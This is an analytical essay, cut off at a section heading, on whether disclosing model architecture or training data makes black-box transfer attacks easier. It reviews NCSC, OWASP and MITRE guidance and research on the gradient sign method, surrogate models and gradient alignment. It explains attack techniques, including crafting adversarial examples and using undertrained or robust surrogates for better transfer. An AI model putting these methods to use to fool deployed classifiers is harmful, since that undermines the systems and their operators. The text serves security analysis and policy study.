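# Why releasing architecture or training-data details can make black-box attacks easier

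## Black-box attacks and the case for withholding details

In a black-box attack, someone tries to make a machine-learning model fail without having a copy of the numbers it learned in training. The attacker can at most send the model inputs and read its outputs. Such attacks work in part because models resemble one another, so an image that fools one classifier will often fool another, even one built by different people. An attacker can therefore build or download a similar model, find inputs that make it fail, and try those inputs on the real system.

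Publishing details of a model, such as its design or training data, therefore seems to help an attacker find a better stand-in for it. Several security bodies have drawn this conclusion and advise developers to limit what they publish. Researchers, auditors and users want the same details for other reasons, and some laws now require developers to disclose part of them. Whether the advice is sound depends on how much the published details help attackers, which researchers can measure, and on what everyone else loses when developers withhold them.

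### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. In the usual illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda and gave it to GoogLeNet, an image classifier of that time. The picture looked the same to a human, but the network now labelled it "gibbon".

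The noise was not random. They computed it with a formula that they named the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here *x* is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and *y* is its correct label. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and θ is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* describes how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction that raises the loss (up or down) and discards the size. Each pixel then moves by the same tiny amount ε in that direction. No single pixel changes enough for a person to notice, but the network combines many thousands of these changes, and because they all raise the loss, together they can cause a mistake.

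The method needs little computation because it takes only one backward pass through the network. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, also describes a variant for an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer. The attacker chooses the label *t* that the model should give and moves each pixel so that the loss for *t* falls. Slower methods take many small steps instead of a single large one. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues found that the single-step method made another type of network misclassify 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

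The formula needs the gradient, and computing the gradient requires the weights θ. An attacker without the weights has to find a usable direction some other way.

### Levels of access and the transfer attack

Researchers classify attackers by their access to the target model, the one they want to fool. A white-box attacker has the weights and can apply the formula directly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs to the model and observe its outputs. Each such input is a query, and queries cost money, take time and may leave traces in the operator's logs. A no-box attacker has to prepare the whole attack without seeing anything of the target.

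With enough queries, a black-box attacker can search for an adversarial example by trial and error on the target itself. Both black-box and no-box attackers can instead use a transfer attack. The attacker gathers whatever is publicly known about the target and obtains a surrogate model, which they fully control and use in place of the target while preparing the attack. Because they have the surrogate's weights, they can run a white-box attack on it. They then submit the resulting inputs to the target. The attack success rate is the share of those inputs that have the intended effect on the target.

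*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE still updates, lists three ways to obtain a surrogate, which it calls a "proxy model". The attacker can train one from gathered data and designs, replicate the target by querying it many times and training on its answers, or use an existing pretrained model. Only replication requires the attacker to interact with the target during preparation.

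That last point explains much of the interest in secrecy. An operator can limit how fast users send queries and watch for suspicious patterns, but an attacker working on their own computer sends no queries. MITRE concedes that query limits may not protect against attacks that need few requests or that run against an offline model. The operator can still harden the model or screen inputs, but has almost no influence over the attacker's preparation except by limiting what the attacker knows.

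### What an attacker can know

How well an attack carries over depends on how alike the two models are, and in particular on how closely their gradients align. To say what makes them alike it helps to break the attacker's knowledge into parts. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, write it as a list of four:

$$\kappa = (D, X, f, w)$$

*D* is the training data. *X* is the set of features the model receives as input, such as pixels for an image classifier or the program properties a malware detector's developer chose to extract. *f* is the learning algorithm and the objective it minimises in training. For a neural network, *f* also includes the architecture, which is the type and arrangement of the layers and the network's overall size. *w* is the list of parameters, or weights.

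A white-box attacker knows all four. For the attacker with limited knowledge, Demontis and colleagues write

$$\hat{\kappa} = (\hat{D}, X, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$$

where a hat marks a substitute of the attacker's own. This attacker collects a dataset, ideally from the same underlying distribution as the real one, picks a learning algorithm, trains a surrogate and so ends up with weights ŵ. From there on, the attack is the same mathematical problem as before. The attacker looks for the altered input x′, no further than ε from the original, that makes the loss as large as possible, and uses ŵ wherever a white-box attacker would use *w*. (Their paper calls this attacker "black-box" but grants them no queries, so under the definitions above they are a no-box attacker. The terms vary a good deal between papers, and it is worth checking which one a given result is about.)

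A developer who publishes the architecture lets the attacker replace much of the guess f̂ with the actual architecture, and publishing the dataset does the same for D̂. An attacker who has both still lacks the weights *w*. Training a neural network normally involves random choices, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the examples, so two runs with the same architecture and data produce different weights. The attacker's surrogate would be similar to the target, but only experiments can show how similar.

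The features have no hat in either line because Demontis and colleagues assume that the attacker knows them. This assumption is mild for images, since everyone knows that an image consists of pixels, but it is stronger for a system that transforms its input heavily before passing it to the model.

### What a developer can disclose

Developers disclose details of *f* and *D* in model cards, papers, blog posts and job advertisements, and these details range from vague to complete. The table lists them from least to most specific.

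| Detail | What it might look like | What it gives the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | "A convolutional network", "a transformer" | A rough idea of *f* |
| Exact architecture and size | The number, type and arrangement of the layers | The design part of *f* |
| Preprocessing | Image resolution and cropping, or how the system splits text into units | *X* |
| Parent model | The name of the pretrained model from which the developer fine-tuned the target | The design part of *f*, and often a starting point for *w* |
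| Data sources | "Public news sites and licensed photographs" | A way to collect a better substitute for *D* |
| The dataset itself | Files that anyone can download | *D* |
| Weights | The file of learned numbers | *w* |

These details are ordered by how specific they are, which is not necessarily how dangerous they are to release. If a parent model's weights are public, an attacker can use its name to find the architecture, usually the preprocessing, and the weights from which the target's own were derived. An attacker who cannot afford to train a large model may get little out of a complete dataset, even though it seems a much larger disclosure than a name. The categories also overlap, because someone who knows the exact parent generally knows the architecture already.

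An attacker who has the model's weights doesn't need a surrogate. MITRE notes that if public material includes pieces of the model actually in production, an attacker can use them to craft adversarial inputs directly. Releasing weights therefore involves separate arguments about white-box access and what people can do with their own copy of the model. The argument for withholding details covers information other than the weights. An attacker with only that information still has to build or borrow a surrogate and hope that the attack transfers.

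### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the case for withholding a given detail looks like this:

1. The closer a surrogate is to the target, the better attacks transfer from one to the other.
2. The disclosed detail makes the attacker's surrogate closer.
3. Without the disclosure, the attacker would obtain neither the detail nor an equally good attack.
4. The harm that disclosure adds is greater than the benefit it brings.

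The conclusion that the developer should withhold the detail depends on all four claims. People who make the argument tend to state the claims about closeness and leave the others implicit, although the others are most likely to decide a practical case. Suppose a company runs an image filter and is considering whether to name the open model it started from. A surrogate built on the same model may fool the filter more often. Withholding the name still protects nothing if attackers can identify the model by sending the filter a few hundred test images, or if an attack prepared on some mixture of other public models works just as well. If withholding the name does offer some protection, the company still has to weigh that against what its customers and outside testers could have done with the name.

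The premises also call for different kinds of evidence. Researchers can test whether attacks transfer better between similar models by training many models and using each to craft attacks on the others, which requires no disclosure from anyone. Whether a disclosed detail makes the surrogate more similar to the target depends on the detail. What an attacker could do without the disclosed details depends on their patience, their computing power, and how many queries the operator allows. Weighing the harm of disclosure against its benefit is partly a value judgement, so experiments on transfer cannot settle it.

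One quantity connects most of these. The gain from disclosure is the attack success rate of an attacker who has a given detail, minus the success rate of an otherwise identical attacker who lacks it. If *S* is the success rate, *K* is everything the attacker already has, and *d* is the detail, then

$$G(d) = S(K + d) - S(K)$$

As a hypothetical example, an attacker might fool the target with 40% of their inputs without knowing the architecture and 55% when they know it. The gain from disclosing the architecture would then be 15 percentage points.

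The gain from knowing a detail should be measured against the best attack available without it. Suppose an experimenter compares a surrogate that shares the target's architecture with one that has a very different architecture. The difference in results equals the gain only if an attacker who did not know the architecture would have picked the second surrogate and stuck with it. A competent attacker might try several surrogates or combine them, so this comparison can make disclosure look more dangerous than it is.

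The gain also depends on what is already in *K*, so the gains from separate details can't simply be added together. Learning the architecture might help an attacker a great deal, but it adds little or nothing if the attacker already knows the parent model. *K* also includes the query budget. With unlimited queries, an attacker may reach the same success rate without the detail, only more slowly. The gain is then close to zero at a generous budget but may be large at ten queries, so a reported gain means little unless the budget is given.

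There is also a limit to how much disclosure can help an attacker. Demontis and colleagues treat the white-box attack as the worst case, which gives an empirical upper bound on the damage an attacker can do. If the white-box attack is a good one, no detail short of the weights can raise the success rate above that bound, so disclosing such details can add at most the difference between the white-box rate and the rate the attacker already reaches. Withholding them therefore protects very little when uninformed attackers already succeed almost as often as white-box ones, but it may protect a lot when they mostly fail.

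### Who makes the argument, and how far they go

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, made this argument in *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022). Its theme "Minimise an adversary's knowledge" applies before development starts, at deployment, and when an organisation retires a system. The NCSC reasons that reconnaissance is often the first stage of an attack in ordinary computer security, and that information about a model's performance, architecture and training data can help an attacker in the same way.

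The NCSC gives the example of a developer who uses transfer learning, a common practice in which an existing "parent" model is trained further on the developer's own data. (Transfer learning is unrelated to transfer attacks, despite the name.) If the public knows which open-source parent the developer used, the NCSC writes, "you are helping an attacker with a transfer attack". The attacker can prepare the attack on a surrogate with the same parent, and the properties that the two models share help the attack work on the target. For this reason, the NCSC considered models made by transfer learning "particularly vulnerable".

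NCSC states the claims about closeness clearly, but on the same page it is more careful about the case for withholding details. It says that sharing designs and research findings benefits everyone who works on machine learning, and that transfer learning reduces cost, training time and carbon emissions. It also notes that the field grew out of academia, where sharing is customary, so details of many models in operation "may already be public knowledge". For those models, it may be too late to withhold them. NCSC asks for a review process in which people from different backgrounds, including non-technical ones, assess the risk before anything is released. This applies to marketing material and privacy policies as well as papers and code.

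The NCSC's 2024 revision, *Machine learning principles*, keeps the theme as principle 1.3 and updates the example. It now says that a developer who reveals the open-source parent "may" become more vulnerable, a weaker claim than two years earlier. The example also covers language models, since outsiders who know that a service runs on a variant of a certain open-source language model can use that knowledge to devise a transfer attack. For real cases, the NCSC refers readers to two studies in MITRE's catalogue that relied on publicly available information, one on evading a product of the security company Proofpoint and the other on replicating GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

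In Principle 3.1 of the 2024 edition, which deals with models already in use, NCSC asks developers to understand "the trade-off between transparency and security". It places attackers on a scale. At the "open box" end, they have complete information about the architecture and weights. At the "closed box" end, they have no prior knowledge and can only send queries and see the model's decision. Learning details moves an attacker toward the open end, even if those details concern how the system prepares its inputs, such as the shape of the input data, rather than the model itself. Unlike the plain division into white-box and black-box, the scale allows for partial knowledge. But it doesn't indicate how far a particular detail, such as the name of a parent model, moves an attacker.

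Much of principle 3.1 is about the model's outputs rather than publications. More detailed outputs, such as those that include confidence scores, can make a successful attack more likely, so NCSC recommends giving ordinary users only the result they need and reserving finer detail for engineers and administrators. It adds that some attacks still work from the bare output, with more effort. A developer can restrict outputs without keeping the architecture out of a paper, or the reverse, and evidence that one measure works does not show that the other does.

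The NCSC's guidance gives reasons both to disclose model details and to withhold them. In its introduction, the centre urges developers to follow the "secure by design" principles that it shares with its American counterpart and other partners, one of which is to embrace "radical transparency and accountability". In its advice on supply chains, it warns that models that were not created transparently carry a higher risk of contamination, and suggests that developers list all the open-source and third-party components in their systems. Buyers therefore need to know a model's origins, while sellers have a reason to keep them secret. They can resolve some of this conflict by sharing details under contract instead of publishing them.

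OWASP's *General controls* is a chapter of the AI Exchange, an open guide to AI security from a non-profit software security foundation. Its DISCRETE control calls for organisations to minimise access to technical details that could help attackers. The stated aim is to lower the probability that an attack succeeds by leaving attackers with less information for selecting and tailoring their attacks. Under this control, organisations should treat technical details as an asset in their security management, with an owner and a classification, and consider the risk before publishing technical articles. When choosing a model, they should also take into account the advantage of using technology that is less familiar to attackers.

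That last piece of advice goes further than anything in the NCSC's principles, since it lets secrecy influence what the developer builds as well as what it publishes. It also comes close to security through obscurity, which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. Cryptographers have advised against this since Auguste Kerckhoffs in the nineteenth century.

OWASP says developers must weigh DISCRETE against another control, AI TRANSPARENCY. Under that control, developers tell users roughly how the model works, how they trained it, what type of data they used and where the data came from, so that users can decide how far to rely on the system. Two of these items, the rough working of the model and the source of the data, are also in the table above. OWASP therefore asks developers to disclose them to users and to be wary of disclosing them to attackers, but attackers can read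 whatever a public website tells users. OWASP's solution is to limit the level of detail, since by transparency it means abstract information about the system. This is sensible, but OWASP gives no rule for deciding when information is detailed enough to help an attacker, so a developer deciding whether to name a dataset gets little help.

MITRE gives the most sweeping advice. In the July 2026 release of its catalogue, under "Limit Public Release of Information", it tells organisations to limit what they make public about the AI technology in their products and services. This includes organisational facts from which an outsider could infer technical ones, such as researchers' names, departmental structure and physical locations. A companion entry, "Limit Model Artifact Release", covers data, algorithms, architectures and saved copies of models, both those used in production and any that are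 representative of them. Neither entry mentions a benefit of publication or recommends weighing benefits against risks. This may be due more to the catalogue's format than to a considered position, since it lists possible defences in one short paragraph each and leaves readers to decide which are worth adopting.

MITRE explains the reasoning behind these entries in the catalogue's descriptions of attacks. Organisations often train an open-source architecture on proprietary data, and an adversary who knows the architecture can build a more realistic proxy. Papers from commercial laboratories often describe a method in enough detail for others to reproduce it, as scientific papers are meant to, but attackers can use that detail too. Company blogs can reveal more practical information, such as the frameworks in use.

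Of the four premises, the three bodies agree on those about closeness. None of them tries to show that the attacker could not proceed without the disclosure, and the NCSC gives a reason to doubt this by noting how much is already public. The NCSC and OWASP leave the developer to weigh harm against benefit, and MITRE's two entries do not address the question.

None of the three gives a figure for the gain from disclosure, either. Their recommendations are based on expert judgement and the general logic of transfer. The NCSC explains that it developed its 2022 principles by "red teaming" a generic machine-learning workflow, which means it played the attacker against a typical development process rather than a specific system. MITRE does grade its attack techniques by maturity. It rates acquiring public AI material as "realized", meaning that attackers have done it in real incidents, and building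 a proxy model as "demonstrated", one grade lower. It rates using an off-the-shelf pretrained model as the proxy as only "feasible". These grades are evidence that attackers can do such things, but they don't measure how many of the attacks would have failed if the developer had kept the architecture private. Measuring that would require running the same attack with and without knowledge of the architecture.

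## Why similar models fail on the same inputs

The first premise is that attacks transfer better the closer the surrogate is to the target. Two models can be close because they share an architecture, a training set or a parent model, or because they respond similarly to small changes in their inputs. Only this similarity in response enters the mathematics of a transfer attack. It can exist between models with quite different architectures, and can be weaker than expected between models with the same one.

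### The angle between two gradients

The fast gradient sign method uses the input gradient, which has one number per pixel. Together, these numbers give a direction in the space of all possible images. A small step in that direction raises the loss more than an equally long step in any other direction. A small step at right angles to it leaves the loss almost unchanged, and a small step in the opposite direction lowers it.

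An attacker without the target's weights has to use the surrogate's arrow instead. Demontis and colleagues worked out what this costs. Write *g* for the target's gradient at the original image and ĝ for the surrogate's. If the attacker changes the image by a small amount δ, the target's loss rises by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \delta \cdot g$$

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The attacker can't compute this, so they pick the δ that does the most damage to the surrogate. For a step of length ε, that is a step straight along ĝ:

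$$\hat{\delta} = \epsilon \, \frac{\hat{g}}{\|\hat{g}\|}$$

The double bars stand for the length of an arrow. (In this derivation ε is the straight-line length of the whole change, whereas in the fast gradient sign method it was the amount per pixel.) Putting this step into the first equation gives the damage to the target:

$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon \, \frac{\hat{g} \cdot g}{\|\hat{g}\|} = \epsilon \, \|g\| \cos\varphi$$

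Here φ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker uses *g* itself, so φ is 0, cos φ is 1 and the damage is ε‖*g*‖. Therefore, cos φ is the fraction of the white-box damage that the transferred attack causes.

The attacker chooses ε, and the target's training fixes ‖*g*‖, so publishing the architecture or the dataset changes neither. It can help this kind of attack only by helping the attacker find a surrogate whose gradient has a larger cosine with the target's. The length of the surrogate's gradient has dropped out, so the gradient's direction matters but the surrogate's sensitivity doesn't.

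### A worked example

Suppose a target model scores an input by multiplying its two features by the weights 3 and 4 and adding the results. A positive score gives the right answer. If an input scores 0.8, its margin is 0.8, meaning the attacker must lower the score by more than that to change the answer. The attacker may move the input by a step of length 0.2.

For a linear model like this one, the arrow has the same direction everywhere and the approximation above is exact. The weights (3, 4) have length 5, so a white-box attacker can lower the score by 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, which is enough. If the attacker instead has a surrogate with weights (4, 3), the step that lowers the surrogate's score most is (−0.16, −0.12). The same step changes the target's score by 3 × (−0.16) + 4 × (−0.12) = −0.96. The table gives the same calculation for two other surrogates.

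| Surrogate's weights | Cosine with the target | Fall in the target's score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), the target itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | Succeeds |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | Succeeds |
| (5, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | Fails |
| (4, −3) | 0.00 | 0.00 | Fails |

An attack built on the surrogate (5, 0) ignores the second feature but still keeps 60% of the damage. It fails only because this input needs 80%. With a step of 0.3 instead of 0.2, it would lower the score by 0.90 and succeed. Making the surrogate (4, 3) more accurate wouldn't help on this input, because its attack already fools the target. A closer match to the target helps only when it raises the cosine past the threshold for a particular input, and that threshold falls as the attacker's permitted change grows.

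Alignment is more surprising in real images because they have many more than two dimensions. In a 784-pixel image, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, positive or negative, so an attacker who guessed a direction would do almost none of the damage of a white-box attack. Any sizeable cosine between the gradients of two separately trained models therefore needs an explanation.

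Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on images of that size, handwritten 8s and 9s from MNIST, a standard collection of digits. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on 5,900 others. The models were several kinds of linear model, support vector machines (which look for the widest gap between classes), and small neural networks. When the cosine between two models was higher, the changes that fooled them were more alike and the transfer attack came closer to the white-box one. They found the same pattern in Android malware detection.

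### Why separately trained models line up

One explanation is geometric. A classifier divides the space of inputs into regions, one for each label, and an adversarial example is a point just on the wrong side of a boundary. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved a limit on how many mutually perpendicular directions an attacker can use to cross that boundary. If a direction needs a cosine of at least α with the gradient to cross, at most 1/α² such directions will work, rounded down and never more than the number of dimensions. In the example above, α is 0.8, so there is only one. If α is 0.2, there can be as many as 25.

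For two simple neural networks trained on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions that fooled the first network, of which 24.87 also fooled the second. Changes picked at random from the space these directions span fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. The overlap was smaller between two convolutional networks, the type usually used for images, where only 2.24 of the 15.18 directions that fooled the first network also fooled the second.

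Researchers measured the distances between the decision boundaries of a logistic regression (a linear classifier), a support vector machine and a neural network. For most pairs, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from a typical input to either one. So an attacker who pushes an input well past one boundary will usually push it past the other too. In one pair of neural networks, inputs were on average 1.64 from the first network's boundary and the two boundaries were 0.32 apart, while the attack moved inputs by 5.

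This suggests that architecture matters little on an easy task, because accurate models of any kind end up with much the same boundary. Tramèr and colleagues made the point more clearly with an attack that uses no surrogate. They took the average images of a 3 and a 7 and shifted each test digit along the difference between them. People could still read the shifted digits, but accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model and from 99.3% to 43% for a neural network. A convolutional network did better, at 76%. The attack requires only a collection of labelled digits, so an attacker could do considerable harm on this task without knowing the architecture.

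The same paper contains a case where transfer fails. It first compares a linear model with a quadratic one (which can also use products of pairs of pixels), both trained to tell 3s from 7s. Attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The images were then altered so that two central pixels had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. No linear model can use this signal, since neither pixel is informative alone, but the product of the two identifies the digit perfectly. After retraining, small changes could still fool each model, but a change that fooled one no longer fooled the other. Both models had the same training data, but their architectures led them to rely on different patterns, which was enough to stop the transfer. The dataset is artificial, and the paper leaves open whether any real one behaves this way.

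A second explanation starts from the patterns that models learn. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary datasets are full of patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. They call these patterns non-robust features. ("Feature" here means something a model computes from the input, such as how furry an animal looks, rather than the raw input.) Suppose there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A feature *f* is useful if it agrees with the label *y* on average:

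$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst small change available:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps a model predict the correct label, but a small change to the input can flip it. Normal training rewards features only for being useful, so a model will learn non-robust features along with robust ones. Two models trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same non-robust features, and a change that flips these shared features in one model also flips them in the other.

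Their best evidence is an experiment with deliberately wrong labels. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". A new model trained only on these pictures did well on normal, correctly labelled ones. Only the adversarial changes linked the training pictures to their new labels, so the changes must have contained information that also helps identify real cats. In a related experiment, they rebuilt datasets to contain only the features that a given model used, and got the same results when they trained a different architecture on the rebuilt data. The effect is therefore unlikely to come from quirks of one network.

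If Ilyas and colleagues are right, an attacker mostly needs data with the same patterns as the developer's training data. That could be the training data itself, but another collection of similar photographs may be enough. Architecture has a smaller effect, by making some patterns easier to learn than others.

The theory doesn't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed some that don't exploit non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) divides non-robust features into two kinds. Some are small patterns entangled with robust features, so they belong in some sense to the object itself, and others are artifacts of the particular dataset. The distinction could matter for disclosure. Any decent set of cat pictures would probably contain the first kind, whereas an attacker might need the actual dataset, or one with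 the same history, to learn its artifacts. The paper doesn't test what an attacker gains from either kind, though.

Recent evidence suggests that whether architecture or data matters more also depends on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared two attack methods on detectors of AI-generated images. With one method, transfer depended more on whether the two detectors shared a backbone, the main body of the network. With the other, it depended more on shared pretraining and training data. The paper's interpretation is that the two methods exploit different kinds of alignment, although it didn't measure gradients directly. According to the paper, a low transfer rate may also reflect a badly matched surrogate rather than a robust target. A developer's report that transfer attacks failed therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model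 is robust.

### When a less faithful surrogate works better

The cosine formula assumes that the loss is roughly linear over the step, which is often untrue for a neural network. An attacker who takes many small steps up the surrogate's loss may end on a local peak that exists only in that surrogate. The surrogate then misclassifies the input but the target doesn't, even if the two gradients were well aligned at the start. A smoother surrogate has fewer such peaks.

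Demontis and colleagues tested this by training a more and a less complex version of each type of model. Complexity means the capacity to fit the training data, which a developer can reduce by regularisation, for example by penalising large weights. Attacks built on the less complex surrogates transferred better on average, for both digits and malware. These surrogates' losses also varied less when the researchers retrained them on a fresh sample of data, which suggests that attacks built on them depend less on which examples the sample happens to contain. Training the surrogates on only a fifth of the surrogate data made little difference. Complex targets, however, were easier to fool because they tend to have larger gradients, so a developer who keeps the target simple reduces the damage from both informed and uninformed attackers.

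For adversarial examples, an attacker who faithfully reproduces a complex target might do worse than one who builds a simpler surrogate. But Demontis and colleagues found that in poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data instead of altering a test input, the best surrogates were generally those whose regularisation matched the target's. Training settings may therefore be more valuable to a poisoner than to an attacker who alters test inputs.

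In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) saved copies of their surrogates throughout training and found that attacks prepared on a half-finished one usually transferred better than attacks prepared on the final version. This result directly tests the "closest copy" idea, since researchers had often assumed that the worst case for a defender is an attacker who trains the same architecture in the same way.

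On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, attacks worked much better with an undertrained surrogate than with a fully trained one. The target was a ResNet18, a common image classifier, which labelled 94.77% of unaltered test images correctly. One attack cut its accuracy to 15.63% when the surrogate was a fully trained ResNet18, and to 2.23% when the surrogate was an undertrained ResNet18. The undertrained surrogate also cut the accuracy of a GoogLeNet, which has a quite different design, to 5.62%, lower than the fully trained surrogate achieved against the matching ResNet18.

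The uninformed attacker does worse on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with a thousand classes. The table shows the target's accuracy after the attack, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

| Target | Same architecture, fully trained | Same architecture, undertrained | Best surrogate of another architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 4.43% | 2.06% | 4.52% |
| SENet18 | 5.63% | 2.53% | 2.33% |
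| MobileNetV2 | 4.55% | 5.29% | 11.25% |
| GoogLeNet | 18.10% | 10.09% | 18.21% |
| DenseNet121 | 8.48% | 2.56% | 12.55% |

For four of the five targets, the best surrogate shared the target's architecture, but for three of those four it was the undertrained version. Against ResNet18, SENet18 and GoogLeNet, an attacker with the wrong architecture and a well-chosen stopping point for training matched or beat the conventional "worst case", or came within about a tenth of a percentage point of it. The last column somewhat overstates the uninformed attacker's success, because it uses the best of four other architectures, picked with hindsight. Choosing the stopping point needs less hindsight, because on CIFAR-10, for all but one of the attacks, the best stopping point was the same for every target. An attacker could therefore find it by practising on their own models.

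Miller and Vosoughi attribute the benefit of undertraining surrogates to two causes. The first is gradient similarity, which rose sharply partway through training. In many cases it stayed high afterwards while transfer got worse, so it can't fully explain the benefit. The second is curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as one moves away from the image. For every surrogate, curvature was lower at the best stopping point than at the end of training. A statistical model using both quantities, plus a constant for each surrogate architecture, explained 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy. MobileNetV2 benefited little from undertraining, and its curvature didn't dip at the half-trained stage. Robust models showed no benefit.

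### Robust surrogates

A robust model is one trained to resist adversarial examples, usually through adversarial training, in which the developer generates such examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) found that robust models make good stand-ins, or surrogates, for ordinary ones, even though adversarial training changes which features a model relies on. The researchers assembled 36 architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, then prepared attacks on eight small surrogates and tried them on sixteen larger targets. The figures are the targets' average accuracy on the altered images.

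| Surrogate | Against robust targets | Against ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Against ordinary targets, a robust surrogate did better than an ordinary one, even though the ordinary one's training was more similar to the target's. The gap was far wider against robust targets. On these averages, an attacker should use a robust surrogate against either kind of target, so learning that a target is adversarially trained wouldn't change their choice. Disclosing that detail would therefore give the attacker almost nothing, even though it sounds sensitive.

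The averages have exceptions. Attacks built on ordinary surrogates transferred strongly to larger models in the same family, such as from DenseNet121 to DenseNet201. Awad and colleagues think that such pairs learn very similar features, and they point out that an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can't count on having a surrogate from the same family. This is an argument for withholding the architecture, although the paper's main result makes the architecture look less important.

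One proposed explanation is that adversarially trained models attend to meaningful parts of the image, such as the head and legs of an ostrich, while ordinary models rely more on texture. A change that disrupts the meaningful parts should affect many models. The evidence is a handful of visualisations, so I consider this explanation plausible but not established.

In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that training surrogates against small adversarial changes improved transfer, but training against large ones made it worse. They describe a trade-off in which adversarial training keeps making the surrogate's loss smoother, which helps transfer, but also turns its gradients away from those of a normally trained target. Past some point, the second effect outweighs the first. This partly contradicts Demontis and colleagues, who found that smoother surrogates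 worked better on average. It may also explain the strong results in *Defense That Attacks*, where the models were trained against changes of at most 2 brightness levels out of 255 and the attacks used 16. By that comparison the models were only mildly robust, although the two papers measure the size of a change differently.

The cosine is also harder to interpret for robust models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) still uses it to compare classifiers, but reports that the gradients of robust ones cluster around zero, as if many pixels had no effect on the models' output. The paper therefore adds a measure of whether an attacker can use a given pixel at all, regardless of the exact size of its gradient.

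### Same design, same data, different weights

An attacker who knows everything except the weights still has to train a surrogate from random initial weights. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, isolated the effect of this randomness. They trained 102 copies of VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, on the same CIFAR-10 data, varying only the initial weights. They used two copies as surrogates and the other 100 as targets. For each of 100 images, they made 100 altered versions on each surrogate, using matching settings, and recorded which targets each version fooled.

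The two surrogates gave the same result, success or failure, in 80% of cases. Most of that agreement came from altered images that fooled none of the models. When Katzir and Elovici excluded those images, agreement fell to 27%, and to 14% when success required one particular wrong answer from the target. An attacker who tests images on one faithful copy therefore learns little about whether a specific image will work on the real system. In a similar experiment with one surrogate and 100 targets, an altered image fooled 36% of the targets on average.

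A determined attacker could probably do better than these numbers. Katzir and Elovici's method leaves the altered image very close to the surrogate's boundary, so a slight difference in the target's boundary is enough to defeat the attack. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks worked by going well past the boundary, and Demontis and colleagues also favour changes that make the surrogate misclassify with high confidence.

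Another of their experiments shows how much an attack's success depends on the target. They prepared attacks on a convolutional network trained on MNIST and tried them on 100 networks with the same design and data, where the average success rate was 8%. They then tried the attacks on 100 random forests, which classify by combining many decision trees and have almost nothing in common with the first network. The success rate was 74% because the forests were easier to fool.

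Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer is not much of a threat in practice, because attackers who must not fail won't rely on it. This seems right for someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system, who has one attempt. It is less reassuring for a spam filter, where the attacker can send a thousand messages and be satisfied if a third of them get through.

### What the first premise can claim

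An attack built on a surrogate model transfers better when the surrogate's gradients point more nearly the same way as the target's, provided the target, the attack and the permitted change to the input stay fixed. The surrogate's loss must also be smooth enough for the attack to follow those gradients without getting stuck. Sharing the target's architecture or training data often helps align the gradients, but it doesn't guarantee alignment and doesn't by itself make the loss smoother.

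The tendency of similar models to fail on the same inputs doesn't mean that the most faithful copy is the most dangerous surrogate, or that every published detail helps an attacker. Nor can a developer use it to predict whether a particular attack will work. Any estimate of how much disclosure helps must also account for what attackers can do without the details, since they can still try to improve a surrogate by stopping its training early or using a mildly robust network.

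## How much it helps to know the architecture

Few researchers have directly measured how much knowing the architecture helps an attacker. More often, they prepare attacks on each model in a group and test them on all the others. The results can still show the gain from disclosure if one compares attacks on the same target that differ only in the surrogate, the model used to prepare them.

The gain may also depend on whether the attack is untargeted, where any wrong answer counts as a success, or targeted, where the model has to give one particular wrong answer. Nearly all the comparisons below use untargeted attacks.

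### Inferring the family from queries

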